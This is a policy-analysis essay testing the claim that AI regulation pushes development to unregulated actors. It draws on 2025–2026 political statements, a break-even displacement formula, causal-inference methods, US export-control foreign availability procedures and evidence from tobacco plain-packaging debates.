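# Testing the claim that AI regulation will push development to unregulated actors

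## The claim, its versions and who makes it

A common objection to regulating artificial intelligence (AI) is that it will move risky work to another country, a less careful company or systems beyond any regulator's reach, rather than reduce it. OpenAI, for example, warned the British government in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that "complex, expensive compliance requirements will give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere". The following year, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new AI models before their release. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Two weeks later he issued a scaled-back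 version that allowed thirty days for testing instead of ninety.

Displacement here means activity that a rule suppresses in one place and that reappears, because of the rule, somewhere the rule does not reach. The displacement claim is the argument that a rule will mainly cause displacement, and so achieve little or make matters worse. An unregulated actor is a developer, seller or state that the rule does not bind in practice, whatever other rules it follows. For example, a Chinese laboratory under strict Chinese censorship law is still an unregulated actor with respect to a New York statute.

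A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which sits in large data centres that are expensive to build and hard to hide. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published them, nobody can recall them. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer gain some of the stronger model's ability without having its parameters. Some parts of AI therefore move slowly while others can cross a border within hours, so a displacement claim that is plausible for downloads may be implausible for data centres.

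### Companies move, rivals overtake, users switch

In the relocation version of the claim, a rule makes work more expensive in one country, so companies move it to another where it is cheaper. OpenAI's submission to the UK's copyright consultation is a full example. The government had proposed to let AI developers copy publicly available works for training unless the rights holder opted out. OpenAI wanted a broad exception with no opt-out. Without one, it argued, investment in infrastructure would flow to countries with friendlier law, researchers would probably follow, and OpenAI would find it harder to expand its research staff in the UK. It also said that if Britain demanded more disclosure about training data than other countries did, developers were "likely to deprioritize the market". A shorter companion statement, *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025), reduced the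 choice to adopting OpenAI's preferred policies or ceding AI leadership to others.

Respondents to the consultation were asked for figures where possible, but OpenAI gave none for the investment or staff that Britain stood to lose. Its main example was Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, which it said US copyright exceptions had made possible. But OpenAI also listed energy costs and planning rules among the factors that decide where a data centre is built, so it is hard to know how much of Stargate to attribute to copyright. Onward, a British think tank, gave a more concrete example. Stability AI, which is based in London, has stated that it does all its training outside the UK. Evidently a company can quite easily train its models outside the country where it has its head office, but this example does not show whether copyright law was the reason. Testing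 that would require comparing where companies trained, hired and built before and after a rule changed with what similar companies did that the rule did not affect.

Much of a rule's effect on where companies develop AI also depends on what the rule covers. A copyright rule that covers only copying done in Britain lets a company train a model abroad and sell it to British customers. OpenAI asked the government to keep that limit, arguing that extending UK law to models trained in other countries would infringe on national sovereignty. That may be sound copyright doctrine, but it means the displacement OpenAI predicted depended partly on a limit that OpenAI itself wanted in the rule.

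OpenAI described a loss of British investment, talent and influence. It did not argue that training a model in the United States is more dangerous than training it in Britain. OpenUK (2025), an industry body for open technology, made a milder prediction in the same consultation, that stricter rules than those of the US or Singapore could leave the UK "lagging in AI innovation and investment". A government can reasonably worry about such economic losses, but evidence for them is not evidence that risky development will move to careless developers.

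The rival-country version of the claim doesn't require any developer to move. American laboratories slow down to comply with a rule, while Chinese laboratories carry on and catch up or pull ahead. Trump made this argument in November 2025 (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, 2025). He was urging Congress to replace state AI laws with one federal standard, and he wrote in a post reported by Quartz that if it did not, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He was comparing a single federal standard with fifty sets of state rules, not with an absence of rules.

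China could catch up without any displacement. If an American rule slows American developers while Chinese developers do what they would have done anyway, the US lead shrinks. That may matter a great deal for military reasons, but the rule hasn't caused anyone to train an extra model. Displacement requires the rival to do more because the regulated country does less, for example by winning its customers or hiring its researchers. The relevant evidence is therefore how the rival responds and whether it could speed up if it wanted to, which is not obvious for a country that still relies on American chips and models.

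In the user version, a rule makes a lawful product worse, more expensive or unavailable, and people who still want it go to a supplier who ignores the rule. Tobacco companies make this argument about cigarette smugglers. In AI, the natural substitute is an open-weight model that a user runs at home, where no company can refuse a request or report it. A related geopolitical worry came up around a September 2026 meeting of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Reuters reporters Rozen and Whittington that the growing strength of Chinese models had made the US administration more anxious that other countries stay "within the American tech ecosystem". Those countries would be buying from legal suppliers, though, and Chilukuri was not talking about the effect of a safety rule. To test the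 user version, one needs to know how many people stopped after a service became restricted, how many downloaded something else, and how many of those had already been doing so.

A rule could send many users to unrestricted models without driving any company abroad. It could also cause a country to lose its lead while its own citizens keep using the regulated product. Evidence about one version of the claim is weak evidence about the others, but people who argue about displacement often apply it to them anyway.

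### What US officials said in autumn 2026

The US government took its case against AI rules to two international meetings that autumn. Before the G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said the US would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The next day, the ministers endorsed a US-drafted document that The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) described as a call to avoid new regulators.

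In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers agreed to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", to keep new rules for gaps that existing law cannot fill, and to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". The document does not mention new regulators or claim that regulation displaces development. The displacement argument came from the US administration, which, Gizmodo reported, considers a hands-off approach necessary if the United States is to beat China. China also signed the principles, according to the US technology adviser Michael Kratsios. They are not binding, so its signature reveals little about how it will regulate. But if both countries did regulate lightly, neither would gain an advantage over the other by doing so.

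On 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI," as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is his name for AI. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. This difference matters because someone who objects only to globalist rules might accept strong American ones. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, also uses "robust" and notes that Trump identified no particular rule.

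On either wording, Trump predicted that regulation would stifle AI, not that AI would go elsewhere. Vice President JD Vance had similarly warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Stifling is easily confused with displacement, but the two lead to different objections. If a rule stifles AI development, there is less of it, including dangerous kinds, and the objection is that benefits are lost. If development is displaced instead, the total hardly changes, and the objection is that the rule did not improve safety. A critic may believe that some firms would shut down and others would leave, but the same piece of work cannot both stop and continue elsewhere.

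### The same premise, used to ask for coordination

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison later put the figure at 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, includes the full text. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need to buy time. But they added that every company and every country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

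That is very nearly Trump's premise, but the signatories drew the opposite conclusion from it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once, if that becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a pause. Press accounts tended to state the premise more strongly, saying that no laboratory or country can slow down alone. The signatories had written only of pressure, and a company or country under pressure could still accept some loss and slow down.

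About 4 percent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement within a day, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories tended to be senior and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement. OpenAI did so a year after it had used the relocation argument in Britain.

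Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. If AI development has that structure, "the others won't stop if we do" is true, but people will take it as a reason to keep racing or to start negotiating, depending on whether they think a verifiable agreement is achievable. The US government has also tried to slow China down, moving days before Trump's APEC speech to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in third countries.

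Some people hold several of these positions together. Beall (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, urged Congress to get American AI into allied countries before China's, but also warned that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "cannot be won – only survived". He proposed outcompeting China commercially and militarily while staying open to a verified deal limited to superintelligence. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September called on the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. Its signatories said they did not see this as a replacement for state, federal or international action. They treated competitive pressure as a reason to have an agreement as well as rules.

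Others reject the premise. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin summarised it as "If we slow down, China won't" and called it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepted for the sake of argument that there is a race, but argued that giving up safety rules makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows innovation appreciably, and the extra speed makes a country safer on balance. He argued that all three assumptions are false. For instance, he said that investment flows toward regulated markets, the reverse of what OpenAI told the British government.

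As evidence that a lead does not last, Abiri cited the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good argument against giving up permanent safeguards for a few months' advantage. But it is also awkward for regulators, because if capabilities spread that quickly, an unregulated actor can soon supply whatever a rule suppresses, which is what the displacement claim requires.

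### Hirschman's futility and perversity

The argument is much older than AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state, and found the same three arguments each time. The futility argument is that a reform will change nothing because deeper forces will undo it. The perversity argument is that the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to cure, as when critics of poor relief said that it produced more paupers. The jeopardy argument is that the reform will endanger something valuable already won.

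The displacement claim can be an argument about futility or about perversity. A rule is futile if the same development continues elsewhere with the same care, and perverse if it continues among people who take less care. Hirschman thought the two arguments were hard to combine, since futility rests on the view that the world hardly responds to policy, and perversity on the view that it responds violently. They are easier to reconcile for displacement, because both outcomes result from development moving elsewhere. Which one applies depends on how much moves and how dangerous it is in its new location. Trump's remark about not getting in the way of a lead is closer to a jeopardy argument.

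The claim's place in Hirschman's catalogue does not make it false. Hirschman granted that some reforms really had been futile and that others had backfired, and a true warning about a perverse effect has the same form as a false one. He also found stock arguments on the reformers' side, including the warning that disaster will follow unless society acts at once. "Pacing the Frontier" fits that description fairly well and may still be right.

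Hirschman's catalogue can justify some suspicion of a claim that is so easy to make, and a demand for evidence from whoever makes it. But Hirschman collected arguments for their form and did not count how often their predictions came true. Without that count, nobody can say whether a warning of this type has a 10 percent or a 60 percent chance of being right.

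## Stating the claim so that it can be measured

In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its AI lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In that form, the warning is almost impossible to refute because it doesn't specify a rule, a deadline, or what Chinese companies would do differently. If China caught up in 2028, Sacks could blame whatever rules existed by then, and if it didn't, he could say the rules had turned out to be mild.

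A displacement claim is testable if it specifies which rule will cause the move, which activity will move, where it will go, how much will move, when, and what would have happened without the rule.

The details of the rule can change the prediction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that severe restrictions on access to AI models are likely to push demand towards providers outside Western regulation, but less so where people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Anyone who predicts the effect of "restricting access" therefore has to say how severe the restrictions are and whether people would have such an alternative.

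The activity should be something people can count, such as researchers employed, compute used for training, or downloads. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a prediction by Konstantinos Komaitis that burdensome British rules would lead hosting providers for online platforms to move their servers abroad. A researcher can check where servers are, although the quoted sentence gives no number or date.

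The destination has to be somewhere the rule does not reach. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that the EU's AI Act covers foreign providers if they intend their systems' output for use in the EU. The Act would still bind a company that moved from Paris to Dubai and kept its European customers. Naming the destination also helps. Abiri cites an OpenAI warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, but considers the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth.

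Any measure of how much development moves has to count the work gained at the destination as well as the work lost at home. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them, uses "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop a technology in a strictly regulated region. Some of that work may go elsewhere, and some may never happen.

With invented figures, and the ninety-day testing period that Trump rejected, Sacks's warning might become:

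> If the United States makes developers wait ninety days for government testing before releasing a frontier model, starting on 1 January 2027, then by the end of 2028 Chinese companies will have used at least 20 percent more compute to train frontier models than they would have without the requirement.

If Sacks meant only that China would overtake a slower America, he would instead have to say how many months the rule would take off America's lead.

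### The foreign availability test

American export law already has a procedure for testing a similar claim. The U.S. Code accepts that export controls which one country applies alone to widely available items are generally "less effective". An exporter can therefore ask the Commerce Department to lift a national-security control because foreign buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. The rules are in part 768 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the department that runs export controls. The claim must meet four criteria:

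- Available-in-fact: the country in question makes the item or can obtain it from a third country.
- Non-US source: the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- Sufficient quantity: there is enough of the item to make the control ineffective. For "controlled countries", which include China and Russia, that means enough to meet their military needs.
- Comparable quality: the item has the characteristics that the US control list specifies and is alike in such things as function, performance and service life.

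BIS accepts sales receipts, shipping documents, eyewitness reports, samples and evidence of spare factory capacity, and says that each criterion usually requires several types of evidence. If the claim succeeds, the government lifts the control or approves the licence, unless there are foreign-policy grounds for refusing or the president overrides the finding for national security. A president who overrides the finding must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the availability within six months, or eighteen with an extension. If the talks fail, the government lifts the control. Under this law, a true claim can therefore lead to an agreement with other countries, which is roughly what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted for AI.

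In July 2014 SEMI, a semiconductor industry association, used the procedure to challenge controls on plasma etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into chips. SEMI said that China could get enough comparable machines from its own manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) defined the equipment by its ability to make features of 65 nanometres or less, with a limit on variation across the wafer, and asked the public for the names and models of Chinese equivalents. According to the determination in the Federal Register (2015), officials then visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory using a Chinese machine. They found in SEMI's favour in February 2015. In May, a rule in the Federal Register (2015) eased the controls by making the machines eligible for a licence exception.

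The procedure has often been slow, and few companies use it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) that few firms had requested determinations and that the Commerce and Defense Departments had trouble agreeing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) found that cases took 16 months on average, rather than the 90 days envisaged in the law, and that Commerce had difficulty getting the evidence it needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) still put the number of respondents at two, with 255 hours of work each. Companies may rarely use the procedure because few such claims would survive scrutiny, or because they find lobbying easier than proving a claim.

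For AI chips, much depends on the quantity criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has a provision for cases where a foreign-made item "performs the same function" as a controlled one, but it doesn't mention how many such items exist. The same rule made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, about four times what China could make for itself that year after adjusting for computing power. On that estimate, China had substitutes but far too few. Quantity is hardly an obstacle for open-weight models, since people can copy them without limit. The dispute there would be about quality, particularly whether the free model is as good at the dangerous task that the rule is meant to prevent.

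But a positive finding does not show displacement. The Chinese etching industry may have grown because the US control kept American machines out, or it may have grown anyway. SEMI would have won in either case. The criteria also do not cover whether the foreign supplier is more dangerous than the American one.

### The displacement rate and the break-even rate

The displacement rate, L, is the rise in unregulated activity caused by a rule, divided by the fall in regulated activity. If a rule leads to ten fewer AI projects at home and four extra ones abroad, the rate is 0.4, or 40 percent. Climate economists call this the leakage rate. It exceeds 1 if unregulated activity grows by more than regulated activity shrinks. It is negative if unregulated activity also falls, which could happen if foreign developers were distilling the models that the rule holds back.

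How much activity a rule can displace and still reduce total harm depends on how dangerous the displaced activity is and how much safer the rule makes the activity that stays. Let Q be the amount of activity before the rule and D the amount the rule drives out. Suppose each unit of activity does one unit of harm before the rule. The rule removes a share s of the harm from activity that stays, and each displaced unit that reappears elsewhere does k units of harm.

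The rule prevents D units of harm at home by driving activity out, and another (Q − D)s by making the remaining activity safer. Of the D units driven out, LD reappear elsewhere and do LDk units of harm. The break-even displacement rate, L*, is the rate at which the harm equals the benefit:

L* = [D + (Q − D)s] / (Dk)

Suppose that Q is 100, D is 10 and k is 3, so the rule drives out a tenth of the activity, and any that reappears elsewhere is three times as harmful. If s is 0.3, the rule prevents 37 units of harm: 10 by driving activity out and 27 by making the remaining 90 units safer. Complete displacement would add 30 units of harm elsewhere. The break-even rate is 37/30, or 1.23, so the rule reduces total harm even if everything it drives out reappears.

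Suppose s is 0 because the rule creates paperwork but makes nothing safer. Then the benefit is only 10 units, and the break-even rate is 10/30, or 0.33. If four of the ten units reappear elsewhere, they do 12 units of harm, so the rule makes matters worse. In Hirschman's terms, the rule is futile at the break-even rate and perverse above it.

With these values of Q, D and k, a rule that removes at least 22 percent of the harm from the activity that stays won't increase total harm, even if all the activity it drives out moves elsewhere. The break-even rate is lower for a rule that drives out more activity. If D were 40 instead of 10, with s at 0.3, it would fall from 1.23 to 0.48. If the displaced work is no more harmful than before (k = 1), the break-even rate can't be below 1 unless the rule makes the remaining work more dangerous.

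In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a reason to expect s to be above zero for many rules. He argues that nobody would delay a clean-air law until China passed one, because the law reduces harm at home whatever China does, and that much the same is true of AI rules against domestic harms such as fraud or violations of property rights. But he warns that a rule against AI cyberattacks could hold back AI that defends against them, which would lower s and could make it negative.

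*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulation moves risk from visible actors to opaque ones, where it is sometimes more intense and less accountable. That is a reason to think k may be above 1, but it is not enough to determine whether k is 1.5 or 15.

The formula also leaves out compliance costs and the lost benefits of lawful AI that the rule deters people from building. If those were equivalent to 10 units of harm in the first case, the net benefit before displacement would be 27 instead of 37, and the break-even rate would be 0.9. Complete displacement would then make the rule a net loss.

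### Thresholds, catastrophes and races

The calculation assumes that harm rises in proportion to activity, which is reasonable for fraud but not for every danger from AI. If one published model is enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon, a rule that cuts the number of developers from ten to one may achieve very little. Even a low displacement rate could then cancel the rule's whole benefit. But a rule that delays the first such model could greatly reduce harm even if it stops few projects.

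Catastrophic risks are difficult to put into the formula even without a threshold. If a careful laboratory had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and its replacement had a one in 1,000 chance, k would be 10. But there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate either probability, and a different guess can easily reverse the result. It is more honest to calculate the break-even rate for a range of values of k and check whether the conclusion changes.

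In a race, the harm may depend on who is ahead. A rule could let China overtake the United States even if L were zero, and the formula would show no harm. Commenting on Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon objected that much of the AI debate assumes a winner-take-all contest beyond some threshold of capability, whereas cutting emissions involves marginal costs and benefits. His objection applies to rules against extreme risks, but much less to rules on fraud.

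 Someone who fears losing a race should estimate the effect on the lead separately, in months or in some agreed measure of capability.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The displacement rate depends on how much regulated activity fell because of the rule and how much unregulated activity rose because of it. Nobody can observe either change directly. Ex post studies estimate these changes after a rule has taken effect, and ex ante studies predict them beforehand.

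Difference-in-differences is a common ex post method. It takes the change in a regulated group and subtracts the change in a similar unregulated group over the same period. If AI research jobs grew by 50 in a regulated country and by 100 in a comparison country, the estimated effect is a loss of 50 jobs. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) sets out the main assumptions, which are that both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the rule ("parallel trends") and that nobody reacted to the rule before it began ("no anticipation"). The second assumption is doubtful for a law passed years before it applies, since companies may leave in the meantime.

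Researchers often check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the rule, which requires at least two observations from that period. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to such studies, calls this check a minimal requirement, because past parallel trends do not guarantee that the groups would have kept moving in parallel without the rule. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes a more cautious approach, in which researchers work out what the data would show if the trends diverged no more after the rule than they ever had before it.

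Governments also don't choose at random when to regulate. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows which ways of selecting the treated group are compatible with parallel trends and how to gauge the bias from those that are not. If a country regulates AI because its industry is booming, and the boom was about to end anyway, a simple comparison will make the rule appear to have caused the slowdown.

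Displacement can also distort the comparison by adding jobs to the comparison country. Suppose that both countries in the jobs example would have gained 75 jobs without the rule, but the rule moved 25 jobs from the regulated country to the other. The regulated country gains 50 jobs and the comparison country gains 100, so the estimated loss is 50 when the true loss is 25. The estimate also leaves out the comparison country's gain of 25 jobs, because the method assumes that its growth was normal. Comparing both countries with a third that the rule did not affect, and that gained 75 jobs, would show both changes and give the correct displacement rate of 1.

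Synthetic control is useful when only one state or country has adopted a rule and no single place closely resembles it. Researchers combine several unregulated places, weighting them so that the mix tracks the regulated place as closely as possible before the rule. They then treat the mix's later path as the counterfactual. As *Synthetic Control* (2026) explains, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, which prevents extrapolation beyond the real places in the mix. If the United States has more frontier AI research than any other country, no weighted average of other countries can match its total, which makes the method difficult to apply there.

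*Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods* (2019) notes that synthetic control normally assumes no anticipation of the rule and no spillovers from it to the comparison places. Displacement is such a spillover. Researchers can leave out the places that activity is likely to have moved to, but *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that this may exclude most of the available places, or those most important for a good match. It proposes estimating the spillovers along with the main effect, which requires knowing their pattern in advance. Few countries have frontier AI developers, so the best comparison for a regulated country is often also the place where development is most likely to move.

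Readers can check the quality of a synthetic control study without redoing it by using the checklist in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026). The checklist covers how closely the weighted mix of comparison places matched the regulated place before the rule, whether the researchers excluded places with similar policies, and whether the result holds without the heavily weighted places.

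Researchers can survey companies before a rule takes effect to learn which provisions they object to and what alternatives they are considering. These surveys cannot show how many companies will move, because a company can say it might leave without committing to do so, and saying it may help to weaken the rule. A survey is more useful if researchers return later to see what the same companies did.

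Ex ante models, which economists have used to study carbon leakage, calculate how companies and customers would respond to a change in costs. They can compare rules that no government has tried and show which assumptions matter most, but their results depend on those assumptions, especially about how readily production moves when costs rise. A model of AI development would need a figure for how many researchers or data centres move for each extra dollar of compliance cost. If its builder guesses that figure, the predicted displacement is largely a guess too.

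### Common measurement errors

Critics of a rule often count an existing trend as displacement. Suppose monthly downloads of unrestricted AI models have been rising by 100,000 every month and stand at one million when a rule begins. Six months later they reach 1.6 million. That is a 60 percent rise since the rule began, but the existing trend would have brought downloads to the same level without it, so the rise is no evidence of displacement.

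The unregulated share of use can also mislead. If regulated use falls from 100 units to 60 while unregulated use stays at 10, the unregulated share rises from 9 to 14 percent although nobody has switched. In a growing market, unregulated use can double while its share falls. Estimates of illicit tobacco in Australia are often given as a share of consumption, so they need to be checked against the amounts consumed. Calculating the displacement rate requires the amounts of both regulated and unregulated use, and an estimate of what each would have been without the rule.

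A change of headquarters is also poor evidence that a company's research has moved. Stability AI could leave London without moving any training, and another company could keep its head office but send its research staff abroad. Counts of relocated start-ups may reflect only a new legal address, perhaps recommended by investors or tax advisers. To find out whether development moved, researchers need to know where a company's technical staff worked and where it trained its models before and after the change of address.

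## Tobacco: predictions of a growing illicit market and what happened

Tobacco companies have warned for decades that stricter rules would send smokers to smugglers. They have used the argument against higher taxes, bans on displaying cigarettes in shops, and plain packaging, which replaces every brand's colours and logo with the same drab design. Many governments went ahead anyway, so researchers could compare the warnings with what smokers did. In Australia, the companies were wrong about plain packaging, which began in December 2012. But by 2025, after years of tax rises, illegal sellers supplied most of the country's tobacco.

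### The industry's estimates of illicit trade

Illicit tobacco is tobacco imported or produced without paying the tax due on it. It includes smuggled genuine brands, counterfeits, loose unbranded tobacco (which Australians call chop-chop), and "illicit whites", which are cigarettes made purely for smuggling into another country. Nobody publishes sales figures for any of this, and many of the best-known estimates came from accountancy firms, such as KPMG and Deloitte, working for the tobacco companies.

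*Tobacco industry data on illicit tobacco trade* (Gallagher, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2018) reviewed independent assessments of the industry's estimates of illicit trade. The review covered 35 papers and reports, found by searching eight academic databases and Google and by asking specialists what was missing. All 35 evaluated identifiable industry data and had no industry funding. In 31 of them, the industry's estimate was higher than comparable independent ones, by 17 to 337 percent. One of those 31 was mixed, with industry estimates too high in eleven countries and too low in five. Only one of the 35 found the industry's figures consistent with independent data.

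Twenty-nine of the assessments criticised how the industry's researchers had collected their data. Empty-pack surveys, for example, count discarded foreign packs but can't distinguish smuggled packs from those that tourists bought legally at home. The industry's surveys also concentrated on cities, where illicit tobacco is probably more common. Some consumer surveys asked separately about counterfeit and contraband cigarettes, and because counterfeits are a kind of contraband, the same pack could be counted twice. One survey asked shopkeepers whether they had "seen, read or heard about" illicit tobacco, so those who knew of it only from the news could have said yes.

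Twenty-two assessments found problems in the analysis and 21 in the presentation. Between 2011 and 2012, KPMG switched from counting packs to counting cigarettes, which raised its estimates. It seems to have done so only in some countries, including Britain, which was then debating plain packaging. Other industry reports gave illicit tobacco only as a share of consumption, which could make a shrinking illicit market look like a growing one.

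Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to assess a report if it looks wrong, so the figure of 31 out of 35 may overstate how often the industry's estimates were too high. The comparison also covers only the size of the illicit market, not whether a rule made it grow. A company could overstate the market by half every year and still be right that a tax rise had enlarged it. The review is a good reason to ignore the industry's estimates, but it doesn't show whether the industry's predictions were right.

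### Philip Morris International's campaign in Britain

A Philip Morris International presentation leaked in 2013 set out a plan to use illicit trade as an argument against introducing plain packaging in Britain. The company planned for other people to make the argument in the press. One of them was a retired police officer who had been its paid consultant since 2011 and whose team went undercover to buy illicit cigarettes.

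*Illicit tobacco trade is 'booming'* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and colleagues, 2020) found 157 items in British newspapers over the next two years that used the industry's data on illicit tobacco. The consultant appeared in 99 of them, and 36 of those mentioned no tobacco company. Freedom-of-information requests to Scottish councils showed that he had told South Ayrshire Council that his team had made fewer purchases in Ayr than in any of the more than twenty towns and cities they had visited. Less than two months later, a newspaper quoted him as saying that the illicit trade in Ayr was "booming". His team had also asked officials where illicit tobacco was likely to be on sale, so its purchases could not represent whole towns, though the press often treated them as if they did.

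According to official figures, the British illicit market shrank from 10 billion cigarettes in 2005–06 to 5.5 billion in 2016–17. Parliament approved plain packaging in March 2015.

Of the illicit cigarettes in seizures that British trading standards officers recorded in 2014, 72 percent were the tobacco companies' own genuine products, 24 percent were illicit whites and 5 percent were counterfeits. Yet only seven of the 157 newspaper items mentioned genuine products, whereas 110 mentioned fakes. None raised the possibility that manufacturers were involved in the smuggling, although Evans-Reeves and colleagues cite extensive historical evidence, and some more recent evidence, that companies took part in smuggling their own brands or at least knew about it. Genuine cigarettes can reach smugglers without the manufacturer's help, so the seizures do not prove complicity. But a manufacturer that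 supplies a country with more cigarettes than smokers there could use can help cause the illicit trade it has predicted elsewhere, in which case the rule is not the only cause of the displacement.

### Plain packaging in Australia

In 2011, David Crow, the chief executive of British American Tobacco Australia, told a parliamentary committee that plain packs would lead to a deluge of black-market tobacco, according to Crikey's *Tobacco boss's struggle with arithmetic* (2011). The industry reasoned that plain packs would be easier and cheaper to counterfeit. Crow relied on a Deloitte report for three tobacco companies, which put the illicit share of the Australian market at 15.9 percent. Cancer Council Victoria's *Illicit trade of tobacco in Australia* (2011) describes how the industry used that figure in newspaper advertisements urging members of parliament to oppose the plain packaging law.

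Crow also predicted a "flood" of legal half-price cigarettes. TobaccoTactics' *Australia* cites a newspaper report in which he said that companies might halve their prices to compete with black-market imports. His own company's decisions would partly determine whether that prediction came true.

Researchers at Cancer Council Victoria tested the main prediction in two ways. Scollo, Bayly and Wakefield, in *Availability of illicit tobacco in small retail outlets*, sent buyers into small shops in the state of Victoria to ask for a cheap brand and then for something even cheaper. *13A.5 Estimates of illicit cigarette trade in Australia* (Bayly, Cho and Scollo, 2019) reports that 13 of the 598 packs bought before the law had the wrong health warnings or a suspiciously low price, compared with 5 of the 878 bought in three later rounds.

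The second test was a telephone survey of 8,679 smokers that ran from six months before the law to fifteen months after it. *Use of illicit tobacco following introduction of standardised packaging of tobacco products* reports no significant increase in any type of illicit tobacco, and use of chop-chop stayed at about 3 percent. The estimates for rarer types were less precise. The odds of a smoker reporting international brands at suspiciously low prices were 3.5 times as high after the law as before it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 18. Use of these brands could therefore have risen by a large proportion, but only about 0.2 percent of smokers reported it.

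The tobacco companies commissioned a KPMG report that estimated that the illicit market had grown by 8.2 percent, but Managing IP's *Do plain packs actually help counterfeiters?* pointed out that the report did not support the argument about counterfeiting. Sir Cyril Chantler, who reviewed plain packaging for the British government, learned that Australia's health and customs departments both considered KPMG's method flawed. The departments pointed to customs data that showed no significant effect, according to TobaccoTactics' *Plain Packaging*.

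Britain, France and Ireland later introduced plain packs too. *Introduction of standardised packaging and availability of illicit cigarettes* (Laverty, Millett and colleagues, 2020) used difference-in-differences to compare them with the 25 other members of the European Union. Between 2015 and 2018, the share of people who had ever been offered black-market cigarettes fell from 19.8 to 18.1 percent in the three countries and from 19.6 to 17.0 percent in the rest. After adjustment for differences between countries and between respondents, the two trends did not differ significantly. The study had data for only those two years, so it could not test whether the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, and it measured offers rather than purchases.

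Jones, Best and Moodie (2025), in *No Change in Illicit Tobacco Use Following the Introduction of Standardised Packaging*, surveyed British smokers about their purchases before plain packs arrived and followed up with the same people three times. In 2016, 13.2 percent reported buying possibly illicit tobacco in the previous three months, compared with 11.2 percent in 2022. About half the original participants had dropped out by then, and there was no comparison country. The estimates from shops, surveys and customs data have different weaknesses, but none of the independent ones shows the surge that the industry predicted.

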